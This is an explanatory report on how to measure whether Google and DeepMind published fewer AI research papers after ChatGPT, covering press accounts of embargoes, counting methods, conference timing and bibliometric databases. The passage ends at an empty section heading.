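# Measuring How Much Research Google and DeepMind Publish

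## Why Google's publication record is in dispute, and how papers are counted

Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, have both published AI research openly for well over a decade. Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google was behind in a market its own research had helped create, and journalists began to report that the company was publishing more slowly and more selectively. DeepMind has replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

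Much of the evidence on whether Google and DeepMind published less after 2022 is public, since papers list their dates and their authors' employers. Bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and their authors, institutions and citations, has standard methods for counting papers from these records. But these methods can give different answers, and the press reports describe several different things that Google may have done.

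### What the press reported, and how DeepMind replied

In early May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Google planned to hold back AI papers until it had used their findings in products. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* reports that Jeff Dean, then the leader of Google Research, the company's general research division, introduced the policy. Until then Google had often published research before building products from it. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which draws on the same Post story, reports that Google acted partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google also adopted new evaluation metrics to move research into products faster.

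A rule of this kind delays a paper until the product is ready, which might take weeks for a small improvement and years for a new type of model. Neither account makes clear what Google intended for research with no expected product, such as a mathematical result about learning.

The Financial Times published the more detailed report on 1 April 2025, two years after Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger of DeepMind with Brain, an AI team within Google Research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relates that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy before publication. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers now needed several approvals for a paper.

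The most widely repeated detail was a six-month embargo. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, it applied only to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes a wait of "up to" six months, which suggests a maximum, while other accounts suggest a fixed term.

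Some of the scientists also said that DeepMind had stopped some papers altogether, rather than just delaying them. One of these papers reportedly compared Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Another revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and DeepMind may have blocked it to avoid looking combative, according to *Shifting Tides*, on joshuaberkowitz.us. DeepMind responded that it follows a responsible disclosure policy, which gives a company time to fix a security flaw before the finder publishes it. A current researcher thought it unlikely that the transformer paper would be published under the new rules.

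These allegations are specific and come from people in a position to know, but only seven people made them, all in one newspaper. Later articles mostly repeat them, so the volume of coverage adds little to the evidence. Scientists who have had a paper refused are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter about refusals. DeepMind did not deny that its rules had changed. It said that it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish, and that the new process spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they could release.

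TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* reports that DeepMind also said it still shares hundreds of papers every year and takes part in the major AI events. "Hundreds" is the only figure in DeepMind's reply. It could mean 200 papers or 900, and DeepMind gave no figure for an earlier year. The reply is also compatible with the complaints, since a laboratory can release several hundred papers on other subjects while withholding a few dozen about its best models. Older press figures don't provide a reliable baseline either. Fox Business put the output of Google Research at several hundred AI studies since 2019, but that total covers about four years and a different part of the company. Comparing it with DeepMind's "hundreds every year" would wrongly suggest that publication had risen steeply.

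Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind from its founding until August 2026, has since conceded part of the point. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame, though an understandable one. He was talking about the AI industry in general and gave no figures, but his remark seems to apply to DeepMind too.

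A fall in the number of papers could also have a cause other than secrecy. Nolan reports that DeepMind has organised itself more closely around improving and selling Gemini, and that in the year to July 2026 it reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors, who had worked on predicting protein structures. Some moved to Gemini projects and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Of the 29 named authors, 13 have left the company. Researchers working on a product write fewer papers, even if their managers approve every one. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of AI staff, told Nolan that DeepMind's growing difficulty in keeping people coincided with the tighter publication rules. But staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those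 companies went public.

### The route from finished research to a published paper

A paper from a company laboratory first needs internal approval. Colleagues or managers read the draft and decide whether the authors may release it. The reported vetting and embargo apply at this step. It leaves no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell a paper that waited six months for permission from one that its authors finished six months later.

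Once they have permission, the authors usually post the paper on arXiv, a free online archive that most AI researchers use. A paper posted there without waiting for peer review is a preprint. Moderators check that a submission belongs on arXiv but don't referee it. Authors can replace the text whenever they like, so Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) use the date of first submission as the publication date in their quarterly study of the most cited AI preprints.

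Peer review comes next, and in AI it happens mostly at conferences. The three main general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each takes complete papers by a fixed deadline, sends them to reviewers, and accepts a minority. The conference takes place several months after the deadline, and authors often revise a rejected paper for the next conference. Work finished in 2022 can therefore appear in the conference figures for 2023 or even 2024.

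Some preprints are posted only after peer review. Zhang and colleagues examined a jump in language-processing preprints in the week of 21 to 27 May 2023 and found that 238 of 964 papers mentioned ACL, a leading conference in that field, in the authors' comments. The deadline for final versions of accepted ACL papers fell in the same week. Those authors had waited to post until the conference made its decision, or at least until their final version was ready. Monthly preprint counts therefore partly follow the conference calendar, and a dip in one month may be due only to a changed deadline.

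Some papers go to journals, particularly when their main readers are outside computer science. DeepMind published its AlphaFold2 paper in *Nature*, so a count of conference papers misses it. The company may also list a paper on its own website, but Google DeepMind describes the list on its publications page as "a selection" of recent research, so it is not a complete record.

A paper from Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how counts can go wrong when a paper appears first as a preprint and then at a conference. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that learns when to use outside tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The preprint, posted in February 2023, has eight authors. The version published at NeurIPS later that year has nine, because Eric Hambro had joined the list. The computer-science bibliography dblp has separate records for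 the preprint and the conference paper. Meta's own site has a third record, also with nine authors, but it gives Jane Dwivedi-Yu's name as Jane Yu. A program that simply added up the records would count three papers instead of one, and might count one researcher as two.

### Credit, shares and citations

Counting a company's papers requires first deciding which papers are its own, usually by affiliation, the institution an author names on the paper. In the Toolformer preprint, seven authors name Meta AI Research and one, Roberto Dessì, names Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. There are two common ways to divide the credit between the two institutions.

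Under full counting, each institution on a paper gets one whole credit, however many of its people are authors. Meta gets 1 and Pompeu Fabra gets 1. Under fractional counting, the paper is worth one credit in all, and the institutions divide it, usually in proportion to their authors:

credit = (authors from the institution) ÷ (all authors of the paper)

Meta then gets 7/8 (0.88) and Pompeu Fabra 1/8 (0.12, as Zhang and colleagues round it in the same example). Counting the conference version instead raises Meta's credit to 8/9 (0.89), while its full count stays at 1.

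Full counting measures how many papers a company contributed to. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring the company's share of the authorship, although it gives equal credit to the person who ran most of the experiments and the person who commented on a draft. The gap between the two counts grows with collaboration between institutions. In Zhang and colleagues' list of the 40 most influential AI preprints from January to September 2023, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has four papers but a fractional score of only 1.49, because its researchers mostly wrote with people from elsewhere.

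The counting method can greatly affect claims about change over time. Suppose a company publishes ten papers one year, all written entirely by its own staff, and ten the next year, each with half of its authors from universities. Its output stays at 10 by full counting but falls to 5 by fractional counting. Real differences are smaller. Between the list for January to June 2023 and the list for January to September, American companies went from 20 of the top 40 papers to 19, a fall of 5%, while their fractional score went from 16.10 to 14.54, a fall of nearly 10%. Someone could therefore choose the method that makes a decline look larger or smaller.

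Even a careful count of papers is hard to interpret without knowing how much everybody else was publishing. AI research has grown very quickly; in the first nine months of 2023 alone, Zhang and colleagues collected 47,331 preprints from four subject categories. Many studies therefore report a publication share, which is an institution's papers divided by all papers in the same venue, field or period. A company that goes from 100 papers out of 2,000 to 120 out of 4,000 has published a fifth more, but its share has dropped from 5% to 3%. Only the increase in papers bears directly on whether the company has become more secretive, since its share may have dropped merely because universities and rival firms hired faster.

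An institution's share also depends on how credit is counted. Full counting credits each institution with the whole paper, so shares add up to more than 100% in any collection that includes joint papers. If the collection were only the Toolformer preprint, for example, Meta and Pompeu Fabra would each hold 100%. Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper, so shares add up to 100% if every author has an identifiable affiliation.

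The last basic measure is influence. A company might keep its total steady by publishing more minor papers and fewer important ones. Citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one, are the usual rough guide to importance, but they take time to build up. When Zhang and colleagues gathered their data in late October 2023, Meta's LLaMA paper, from that February, had 2,243 citations, while Baichuan 2, a September paper on a Chinese language model, had 24. Both papers made the top 40 when Zhang and colleagues compared each paper with others posted in the same week. Raw citation counts would make almost any company seem to have stopped doing important work a few months before the count.

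The simpler remedy is a citation window, which means counting only the citations a paper receives within a fixed period after publication. With a two-year window, a paper from January 2020 and one from January 2023 have had the same time to attract citations. However, recent papers cannot be compared until that period has ended. An analyst working in December 2026 cannot rank papers published after December 2024, and so has no figures for the period since the Financial Times described the embargo.

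## Decide what "Google" and "published less" mean

Whether Google published less after 2022 can depend on how the terms are defined. "Less" may refer to the number of papers or to Google's share of a growing field. "Google" may include or exclude DeepMind, and the April 2023 merger moved a whole team of researchers between the two. "After 2022" is also unclear, because a conference paper appears many months after it is finished. An analyst should settle these definitions before looking at any totals, because afterwards it is too easy to prefer the one that gives the expected answer.

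### Four meanings of "published less"

The plainest meaning is that the company released fewer papers:

change in papers = (papers in the later period ÷ papers in the earlier period) − 1

This needs a complete list of the company's papers for both periods, without duplicates. It needs no data on other institutions, so there is less to get wrong.

"Less" can also mean a smaller publication share:

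publication share = the company's papers ÷ all papers in the same venue or field

The total has to follow the same rules as the company's own count, and sources disagree about the total even for a single conference. NeurIPS (2022) reported 2,905 accepted papers at that year's conference. Zavrel (2022), in *A Guide to NeurIPS 2022*, lists 2,672 main papers and 163 in a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, for a total of 2,835. Most of the gap is probably due to 69 journal papers that were also presented there. DeepMind (2022) announced 47 papers at the conference, or 1.7% of Zavrel's total. But Zavrel also mentions more than 700 papers at workshops, which are smaller, single-topic meetings held alongside the main conference. Adding those to the total without adding DeepMind's own workshop papers to its 47 lowers the share to 1.3%. An analyst who did this in one year but not the year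 before would report that DeepMind's share fell by a fifth even if it hadn't changed.

A third possibility is that each researcher published less:

papers per researcher = the company's papers ÷ the company's researchers

This requires the number of research staff in each period. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports the size of its whole workforce, most of which never writes a research paper. The usual substitute is the number of different people who list the company as their affiliation on a paper that year, but this has a serious flaw, as an example below shows.

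Finally, the company may have published less of one kind of work:

papers of one kind = the company's papers that fit a fixed description

Dividing this by all the company's papers shows how its mix of subjects has changed. This meaning is closest to what DeepMind's scientists alleged. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, which excerpts a report of the Financial Times story. No database has a category for such innovations, so an analyst has to choose a substitute, such as papers on training large language models, write down which papers qualify, and apply the same rule to every year. Searching for keywords is risky because vocabulary changes. Few papers used the phrase "generative AI" in 2019, so a search for it would show a steep rise at almost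 any laboratory.

An invented laboratory shows how far apart the four answers can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's papers | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| All papers in the field | 4,000 | 6,000 | +50% |
| The laboratory's researchers | 400 | 500 | +25% |
| Publication share | 5% | 4% | −20% |
| Papers per researcher | 0.50 | 0.48 | −4% |
| Papers on training large models | 60 | 30 | −50% |

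The laboratory published a fifth more papers in total but half as many on the subject that matters most to competitors, so it and a critic could truthfully make opposite claims about its output. The total rose because papers on other subjects increased from 140 to 210. The laboratory's share of publications fell only because the field grew faster than its output (1.20 ÷ 1.50 = 0.80), and its papers per researcher fell only because its staff also grew faster (1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96), so neither fall is evidence of secrecy.

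Growth of that size is realistic. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 main papers in 2021, and RBC Borealis (2023), a Canadian bank's AI research institute, put the number for 2023 at 3,500. The increase is 40% to 50%, depending on whether the 2021 total includes the datasets track. A company that published the same number of papers there in both years would have lost about 30% of its share.

Using authors to estimate staff can hide a fall in publishing. Suppose that everyone on the same laboratory's staff normally publishes, and that in year 2 managers block every paper by 50 of the 500 researchers, who would have written 24 of the 240 papers. The public record then shows 216 papers by 450 people, which is still 0.48 each, because the blocked researchers are missing from both the paper count and the author count. Fast hiring distorts the measure in the other direction, since new staff count as researchers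 for months before they finish a paper.

All four measures also treat papers as equally important. At NeurIPS 2022 DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training. DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of training they received, and noted that the result had already shaped other models. If DeepMind had withheld the paper, competitors would have lost an important result, but DeepMind's total would have fallen only from 47 to 46.

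The number of papers is the best main measure for the dispute about Google because it needs the fewest assumptions. Publication share is useful context alongside it. A count of papers on large models would test the allegation more directly, but it depends heavily on how the analyst classifies papers, so the analyst should publish the full list for others to check. Papers per researcher is hardly worth calculating without real staff numbers.

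### Which parts of Google to count

The two press reports concern different parts of the company. According to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which quotes the Washington Post, Jeff Dean announced the 2023 rule that February to his staff, which included Brain. DeepMind was still separate, so a count of DeepMind's papers alone would leave out the researchers who first heard the rule. The 2025 Financial Times story is about Google DeepMind, which by then included Brain.

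Google DeepMind dates the merger to 20 April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Google Research, without Brain, would continue to work on algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate, and responsible AI. Dean became chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind.

A reorganisation like this changes each unit's count even if everyone writes as many papers as before. Suppose Brain produces 90 papers a year, the rest of Google Research 60, and DeepMind 50, with no joint papers. After Brain moves to DeepMind, Google Research drops from 150 papers to 60 and DeepMind rises from 50 to 140. One analyst could report that Google Research had cut its publications by 60%, and another that DeepMind had nearly tripled its own, although the company published 200 papers a year both before and after the move.

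DeepMind announced 47 papers at NeurIPS 2022, and Google DeepMind (2023) announced more than 180 at NeurIPS 2023, when the company was supposedly becoming more secretive. This almost fourfold rise doesn't show that the same group published more, because Brain's staff joined between the two announcements. The later figure also covers "the main conference and workshops", while the earlier announcement mentions only panels and poster sessions, so it seems to leave out workshop papers.

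Including workshop papers could change the count considerably. In 2023, NeurIPS set a deadline of 17 May for main papers and suggested 29 September for workshop papers, a week after authors learned whether the main conference had accepted their work. Authors could therefore submit a rejected paper to a workshop. Many workshops also accept short or unfinished papers, and an analyst would count the same work twice if a full version later appeared at another conference.

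A rough calculation shows that DeepMind's original staff need not have published any faster. Synced (2021), an AI news site, reported 177 papers for Google and 81 for DeepMind at NeurIPS 2021. Brain's part of the 177 is unknown, but if it was half, or about 88, adding DeepMind's 47 gives 135. The conference grew by roughly a quarter between 2022 and 2023, so if these researchers had kept their share of it, they would have had about 167 papers. A dozen or so workshop papers would bring the total to 180. The assumption about Brain is only a guess, and the calculation ignores joint papers. Still, it suggests that the fourfold rise came mostly from a change in who and what DeepMind was counting.

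Adding Google's other list would make matters worse. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2023* (2023) announced more than 170 accepted papers, and it is tempting to add this to Google DeepMind's 180 and arrive at 350. At least three papers feature in both announcements, however. One found that locating where a language model stores a fact doesn't help in editing that fact, another trained an agent to operate a computer from screenshots, and the third was about representing many features efficiently in very large recommendation systems. Google DeepMind described only a selection of its papers, so the true overlap is probably much larger. The correct sum is:

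distinct papers = papers on list A + papers on list B − papers on both lists

If the two lists share only three papers, they contain about 347 distinct papers. If Google DeepMind's list includes nearly everything on the other one, the total is little more than 180. The announcements don't show where in that range the total falls.

The best series is therefore one for all of Google. It includes every paper on which at least one author lists a Google or DeepMind unit, and counts each paper once, regardless of how many units are listed. A joint paper by Brain and DeepMind researchers in 2022 counts once, as does a paper by the same people in 2024, when they all work for Google DeepMind, so the merger doesn't change how they are counted. The total also stays the same if a source replaces an old unit name with a new one. For example, Google DeepMind's event page *NeurIPS 2022* lists two of that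 year's organisers, Shakir Mohamed and Danielle Belgrave, under "Google DeepMind", which did not exist until April 2023. The conference's own fact sheet lists them under DeepMind.

Counting each paper once still gives Google full credit for work it did largely with others. DeepMind described 35 of its 47 papers in 2022 as external collaborations, so its fractional score would be well below 47. A fractional series is worth calculating as a check, because a company that becomes more secretive might stop working with universities before it stops publishing.

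A series for all of Google also has a drawback, because growth in one unit can hide a clampdown in another. An analyst mainly interested in DeepMind can add a second series that combines Brain and DeepMind before the merger and follows Google DeepMind after it. This second series will be less reliable, because it requires separating Brain's papers from those of the rest of Google Research.

### Which conferences a change in early 2023 could affect

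The conferences in the table below opened about six to just over seven months after their paper deadlines. The dates come from the organisers, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, except for the NeurIPS 2022 deadline, which comes from ServiceNow AI Research's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2022*.

| Conference | Papers due | Conference opened | Deadline relative to the February 2023 rule |
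|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 19 May 2022 | 28 November 2022 | Nine months before |
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | 1 May 2023 | Over four months before |
| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | 23 July 2023 | Days or weeks before |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 10 December 2023 | About three months after |
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | 7 May 2024 | Over seven months after |

ICLR 2023 stopped taking papers two months before ChatGPT came out, so a low count for Google there would not be evidence of how it responded to ChatGPT. It is the easiest conference to misread because it opened in the same month that the Washington Post described Google's new rule. ICML 2023 is a little less clear. Authors submitted their papers before Dean's announcement, so Google could not have stopped the submissions, but final versions were not due until 31 May, so it could in principle have withdrawn some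 accepted papers.

NeurIPS 2023 was thus the first of the three main conferences at which the rule could have kept papers from being submitted, and even there it could have had only part of its effect. Approval rules work quickly, because a manager can refuse a finished draft on the day the rule begins. If Google instead moved researchers from open-ended work to products, the effect would take longer to show. Someone who began a nine-month project in March 2023 would finish in December, miss the deadline for ICLR 2024, and submit to ICML early in 2024 for that summer's conference. A normal count at NeurIPS 2023 would therefore be some evidence against a broad ban on publication, but very weak evidence against a change in what Google's researchers worked on.

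A 2023 total for the three conferences combines two whose deadlines fell before the rule with one whose deadline fell after it. The first calendar year in which all three deadlines came after the rule is 2024. It is better to order conferences by submission deadline than to total them by calendar year, and to treat NeurIPS 2023 as a transition.

A delay also affects publication counts differently from a ban. If a laboratory finishes 20 papers a month and, starting in January, holds each one for six months, it releases 120 papers that year instead of 240. The next year it releases 240 again. An analyst who compared the year before the rule with the second year under it would find no change, even though the embargo was still in force. Conference deadlines can lengthen the delay slightly. A paper that was ready for NeurIPS in May 2023 but had to wait until November would also have missed ICLR's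 September deadline, and would have reached ICML in the summer of 2024, seven months after NeurIPS.

The stricter vetting at DeepMind is harder to date. The Financial Times reported it in April 2025, but the rules must have been in force for some time before that if former employees had experienced them. An analyst can look for a change after early 2023, but shouldn't pick the largest dip in the later years and assume the vetting began then.

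### Why one earlier year is not enough

The usual comparison of one year before ChatGPT with one year after is unreliable, as DeepMind's NeurIPS record shows. Synced counted 81 DeepMind papers at NeurIPS 2021, and DeepMind itself counted 47 in 2022, a fall of 42%. Researchers submitted the 2022 papers six months before ChatGPT existed, so the fall cannot be a response to it. Part of the fall may not be real, because Synced and DeepMind may have treated the datasets track or joint papers differently.

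Suppose DeepMind's original staff had 60 papers at a later NeurIPS. That would be 28% more than in 2022 but 26% fewer than in 2021. It would be 6% fewer than the average for those two years, 64, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

Some of the variation between years is luck in peer review. If DeepMind submitted 180 papers and each had a 26% chance of acceptance, the overall rate for NeurIPS 2021, it would expect about 47 acceptances. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that number, would be √(180 × 0.26 × 0.74), or about 6. A laboratory that did equally good work every year could easily have 41 papers accepted one year and 53 the next, an apparent rise of 29%. But a drop from 81 to 47 is too large to be explained by luck, so either the papers were counted differently or DeepMind submitted fewer.

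A sounder baseline averages at least three years of conferences whose deadlines came before ChatGPT's release, and shows each year's count so that readers can see how much it normally varies. ICML 2023 is best left out because its deadline fell between ChatGPT's release and Google's rule. The counts for all years should come from the same source. NeurIPS was entirely online in 2020 and 2021, and the pandemic may have affected how much people wrote, which is another reason not to rely on either year alone.

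The announced totals are too imprecise to show whether Google published less, even when they cover all of Google. In 2021 Google and DeepMind had between 177 and 258 distinct papers at NeurIPS. The low figure assumes that Google's count included every DeepMind paper, and the high figure assumes that it included none. The range for 2023 is about 180 to 347, with some workshop papers included. Google's output at NeurIPS could therefore have fallen by as much as 30% or nearly doubled between those two years. To narrow that range, an analyst has to check the individual papers and identify Google's authors in the same way for every year.

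## Choose a database and assign papers to Google

A count for all of Google needs a source that lists papers, dates and authors' affiliations in the same way every year. Several sources nearly do this, but each misses some of Google's papers. This barely affects the trend if the missing share stays steady, but a changing share can make a company look more secretive than it is or hide a real fall in its output.

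### What each source includes and misses

OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research publications, and Web of Science and Scopus are older subscription databases. OpenReview, which ICLR and, in recent years, NeurIPS and ICML have used for peer review, has user profiles that include employment history. An analyst can also take affiliations from the PDFs of papers, or start from the publication lists on Google's websites.

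| Source | What it includes | How it identifies Google | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Articles, conference papers and preprints in all fields | Software matches affiliation text to a register of institutions | Missing affiliations, and coverage that changes over time |
| Web of Science, Scopus | Mainly journals, with some conferences | Standardised institution names | Gaps at AI conferences |
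| OpenReview profiles | Submissions to conferences that use the site | Employers and dates that authors enter themselves | Out-of-date profiles, and little for earlier years |
| PDFs of papers | Whatever the analyst collects | The affiliation printed on the paper | Extraction errors, and a lot of work |
| Google's own lists | Papers that Google chooses to list | No matching needed | Google decides what to list and when |

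According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, its software matches the text in which authors name their employer to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public register that gives each institution a code. The software also merges records it identifies as the same work. The catalogue began with the last release of Microsoft Academic Graph, since discontinued, and now draws on arXiv, publishers and thousands of university repositories. Because the catalogue changes daily, an analyst should save a dated copy before counting papers.

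Web of Science and Scopus are poor choices for measuring AI research. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied AAAI and IJCAI, two long-running general AI conferences, and found that existing databases omitted the conferences' papers or recorded them inaccurately. They reported the same problems with some open databases, including Microsoft Academic Graph.

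They therefore collected 20,549 PDFs from 2010 to 2023. One program extracted 25,581 different affiliation strings, and another matched 22,408 of them, or 88%, to only 2,648 institutions in ROR. Deciding which of the doubtful cases were companies still took about 35 hours of manual work. An analyst interested only in Google would need much less time, because searching for a few names would be enough to classify most of the unmatched strings.

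Their results also show how much the choice of conference matters. Google has only 57 papers with university co-authors at AAAI and IJCAI over the whole period, while Microsoft Research Asia has 612. Yet Synced counted 177 Google papers at NeurIPS in 2021 alone. The ranking lists Microsoft Research Asia separately from the rest of Microsoft, which has 407 papers, and the same treatment would separate DeepMind from Google.

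COMET (2026), a project on open research metadata, has extracted affiliations from about 2.8 million arXiv papers, covering the archive up to December 2025. It matched 75.8% of the 12.1 million author-affiliation pairs to ROR. The dataset keeps the original affiliation text for the rest, so an analyst can search it for "Google" and "DeepMind". It leaves out about 10,000 papers that were too long for the language model used for extraction. These may include Google's reports on its Gemini models, which have very long author lists.

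OpenReview profiles record a person's career, which may not match the affiliation on a particular paper. If a researcher left Google for a start-up in 2024, an analyst who looked only at current employers would credit the start-up with the researcher's old Google papers. The dates in the profile prevent this mistake if the researcher has filled them in. ICLR also makes rejected submissions public on OpenReview, so an analyst can check whether Google submitted fewer papers or reviewers accepted fewer.

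Google's own lists avoid the matching problem but are untidy. Google Research's *Publications* has 11,943 entries. Some are dated 2027 and marked "Sent for review", so a count by year would show output for a year that hasn't begun. An older copy of the list, with papers from 2024 at the top, has 10,129 entries. The difference of 1,814 isn't the number of papers Google published in between, because Google can add old papers or remove entries at any time. Google DeepMind's *Publications* had just 268 entries in December 2023, when the company took more than 180 papers to NeurIPS. These lists are more useful for testing a database, because an analyst can check whether it credits each listed paper to Google.

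OpenAlex is the best starting point because it is free, includes both preprints and conference papers, and preserves the original affiliation text. But its links between papers and companies need checking.

### How Epoch AI built its dataset

In *Who is leading in AI?*, a study from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) used OpenAlex to compare companies' publications and citations. They first chose 25 companies based on their most cited papers and their notable AI systems. They then collected every work dated from January 2010 to 1 June 2023 that OpenAlex had labelled as AI or machine learning and linked to one of those companies. After dropping two companies that had made the list because of a single outlier, they had 66,175 works.

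OpenAlex treats a company's offices in different countries as separate institutions. Cottier and colleagues merged these offices by searching for keywords in the institutions' names, partly because the office labels were unreliable. For example, OpenAlex had credited one well-known image-recognition paper to "Meta (Israel)", although its Meta author had no known connection with that office. The researchers kept DeepMind separate from Google because it had long operated independently. The dataset has 10,094 publications for Google and 755 for DeepMind.

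OpenAlex had linked only 81 works to OpenAI, although a search of the original affiliation text found 236 that mentioned the company. The database had missed even the paper on GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Cottier and colleagues took titles from OpenAI's website, found them in OpenAlex and added 82 works by hand, bringing the company's total to 163.

DeepMind had the same problem to a lesser degree. The text search found 1,182 works, and OpenAlex had linked 801 to DeepMind, or 68% as many. Some of the other 381 may be duplicates or mention DeepMind only as a former employer, but probably not all of them. Cottier and colleagues corrected only OpenAI's record, where the gap was much larger relative to the company's output.

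If OpenAlex linked 68% of DeepMind's papers every year, the totals would be too low but the trend would be right. If the linked share changed, the trend could be wrong. Suppose DeepMind published 200 papers one year and 160 a few years later, while the linked share rose from 68% to 85%. OpenAlex would show 136 papers in both years, hiding a 20% fall. If DeepMind kept publishing 200 papers while the linked share fell from 68% to 51%, OpenAlex would show a false 25% drop, from 136 to 102.

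OpenAlex's coverage changed during the years that matter most. Microsoft Academic Graph stopped adding new entities in May 2021, so Cottier and colleagues found less data in OpenAlex for 2022 and, to a lesser extent, 2021. A yearly chart of their data could therefore show an apparent drop in company publishing just before ChatGPT appeared. In 2024, OpenAlex began reading the full text of PDFs to find more affiliations. An analyst who used a 2023 copy of OpenAlex for the early years and a 2026 copy for later ones might see an increase caused entirely by better software.

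Manual corrections can also distort a trend. Companies' websites tend to feature recent papers, so an analyst who uses these sites to find missing papers will probably add a larger share of those from later years than from earlier ones. The company's output will then seem to have grown faster than it did.

The dataset did well in a test of its AI labels, in which Cottier and colleagues found 125 of 128 arXiv papers on notable AI systems. Obscure papers are probably more likely to be missing. Some affiliations were also wrong. For example, OpenAlex had credited OpenAI with AlexNet, a famous 2012 paper on image recognition, because one author was working there when a journal republished it in 2017. The main limitation for the Google dispute is that the dataset ends only about four months after Google's February 2023 rule.

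### Why published totals disagree

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes a Research Almanac that includes totals for companies. It also has a separate company tracker, with pages such as *Alphabet (including Google)*. Both use a collection of more than 280 million articles that combines OpenAlex, arXiv and three other sources, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative (COKI) counts publications to measure how many are free to read. It has separate pages for parts of Google, including *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)* and *Google (United Kingdom)*.

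| Source | Part of the company | Subjects | Years | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO Almanac, earlier edition | Google | AI | 2017–2022 | 7,356 |
| ETO Almanac, current edition | Google | AI | 2019–2024 | 4,575 |
| ETO company tracker | All of Alphabet | AI | 2013–2023 | 9,420 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Google without DeepMind | AI | 2010–June 2023 | 10,094 |
| Cottier and colleagues | DeepMind | AI | 2010–June 2023 | 755 |
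| COKI | Google (United States) | All | 2000–2023 | About 23,000 |
| COKI | Google (United Kingdom) | All | 2002–2024 | 585 |
| COKI | Google DeepMind (United Kingdom) | All | 2002–2025 | About 1,400 |

ETO almost certainly counted differently in the two Almanac editions, so the lower figure in the later edition doesn't show that Google's output collapsed. The earlier figure covers 2017 to 2022, and the later one covers 2019 to 2024. If ETO had counted the same way both times, Google would have published 2,781 more AI articles in 2017 and 2018 than in 2023 and 2024. It would then have averaged at least 1,390 a year in 2017 and 2018, but at most 1,144 a year from 2019 to 2022. Yet ETO's tracker shows Alphabet's AI research growing by an average of 20.8% a year from 2018 to 2021.

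ETO's October 2025 update may explain this. According to its change log, ETO updated its underlying sources, its classification of research fields and the model that matches affiliations to organisations. ETO's article collection doesn't group units under their parent company, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can count as separate organisations. If the new model distinguishes these names more finely, ETO would assign fewer papers to "Google" even if the company published as much as before.

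The company tracker counts many subsidiaries under their parent companies, so its total is for Alphabet. In a later version, from December 2024, ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* lists 11,213 AI publications for Alphabet, 19% more than the 9,420 in the table, and ranks it first instead of second. The tracker covers about ten years at a time, so the later version probably dropped an early year and added a recent one. ETO's sources may also have added older papers in the meantime.

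COKI's total of 1,400 DeepMind publications is low for a count that covers all subjects and 24 years. Some of the matches are probably wrong, because the count starts in 2002, eight years before DeepMind existed. COKI also seems to miss many conference papers. Its chart shows no year with more than about 220 DeepMind publications, although the company announced more than 180 for NeurIPS 2023 alone. COKI found arXiv copies of only 346 of the 1,400, surprisingly few for an AI laboratory.

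Totals can also agree by coincidence. ETO estimates that AI made up 40.8% of Alphabet's public research from 2013 to 2023, which implies about 23,100 publications on all subjects. COKI lists about 23,000 for Google in the United States, but that total covers more than twice as many years and a smaller part of the company, so the totals can't be measuring the same thing.

Scope affects publication share even more. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the world's output at about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, so Google's 7,356 would be 0.6%. At NeurIPS 2021, Google's 177 papers were 7.6% of the main papers. Missing affiliations can further lower Google's share in ETO's data, because ETO includes articles without them in the field's total but may leave them out of organisations' totals.

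### Where to find yearly figures

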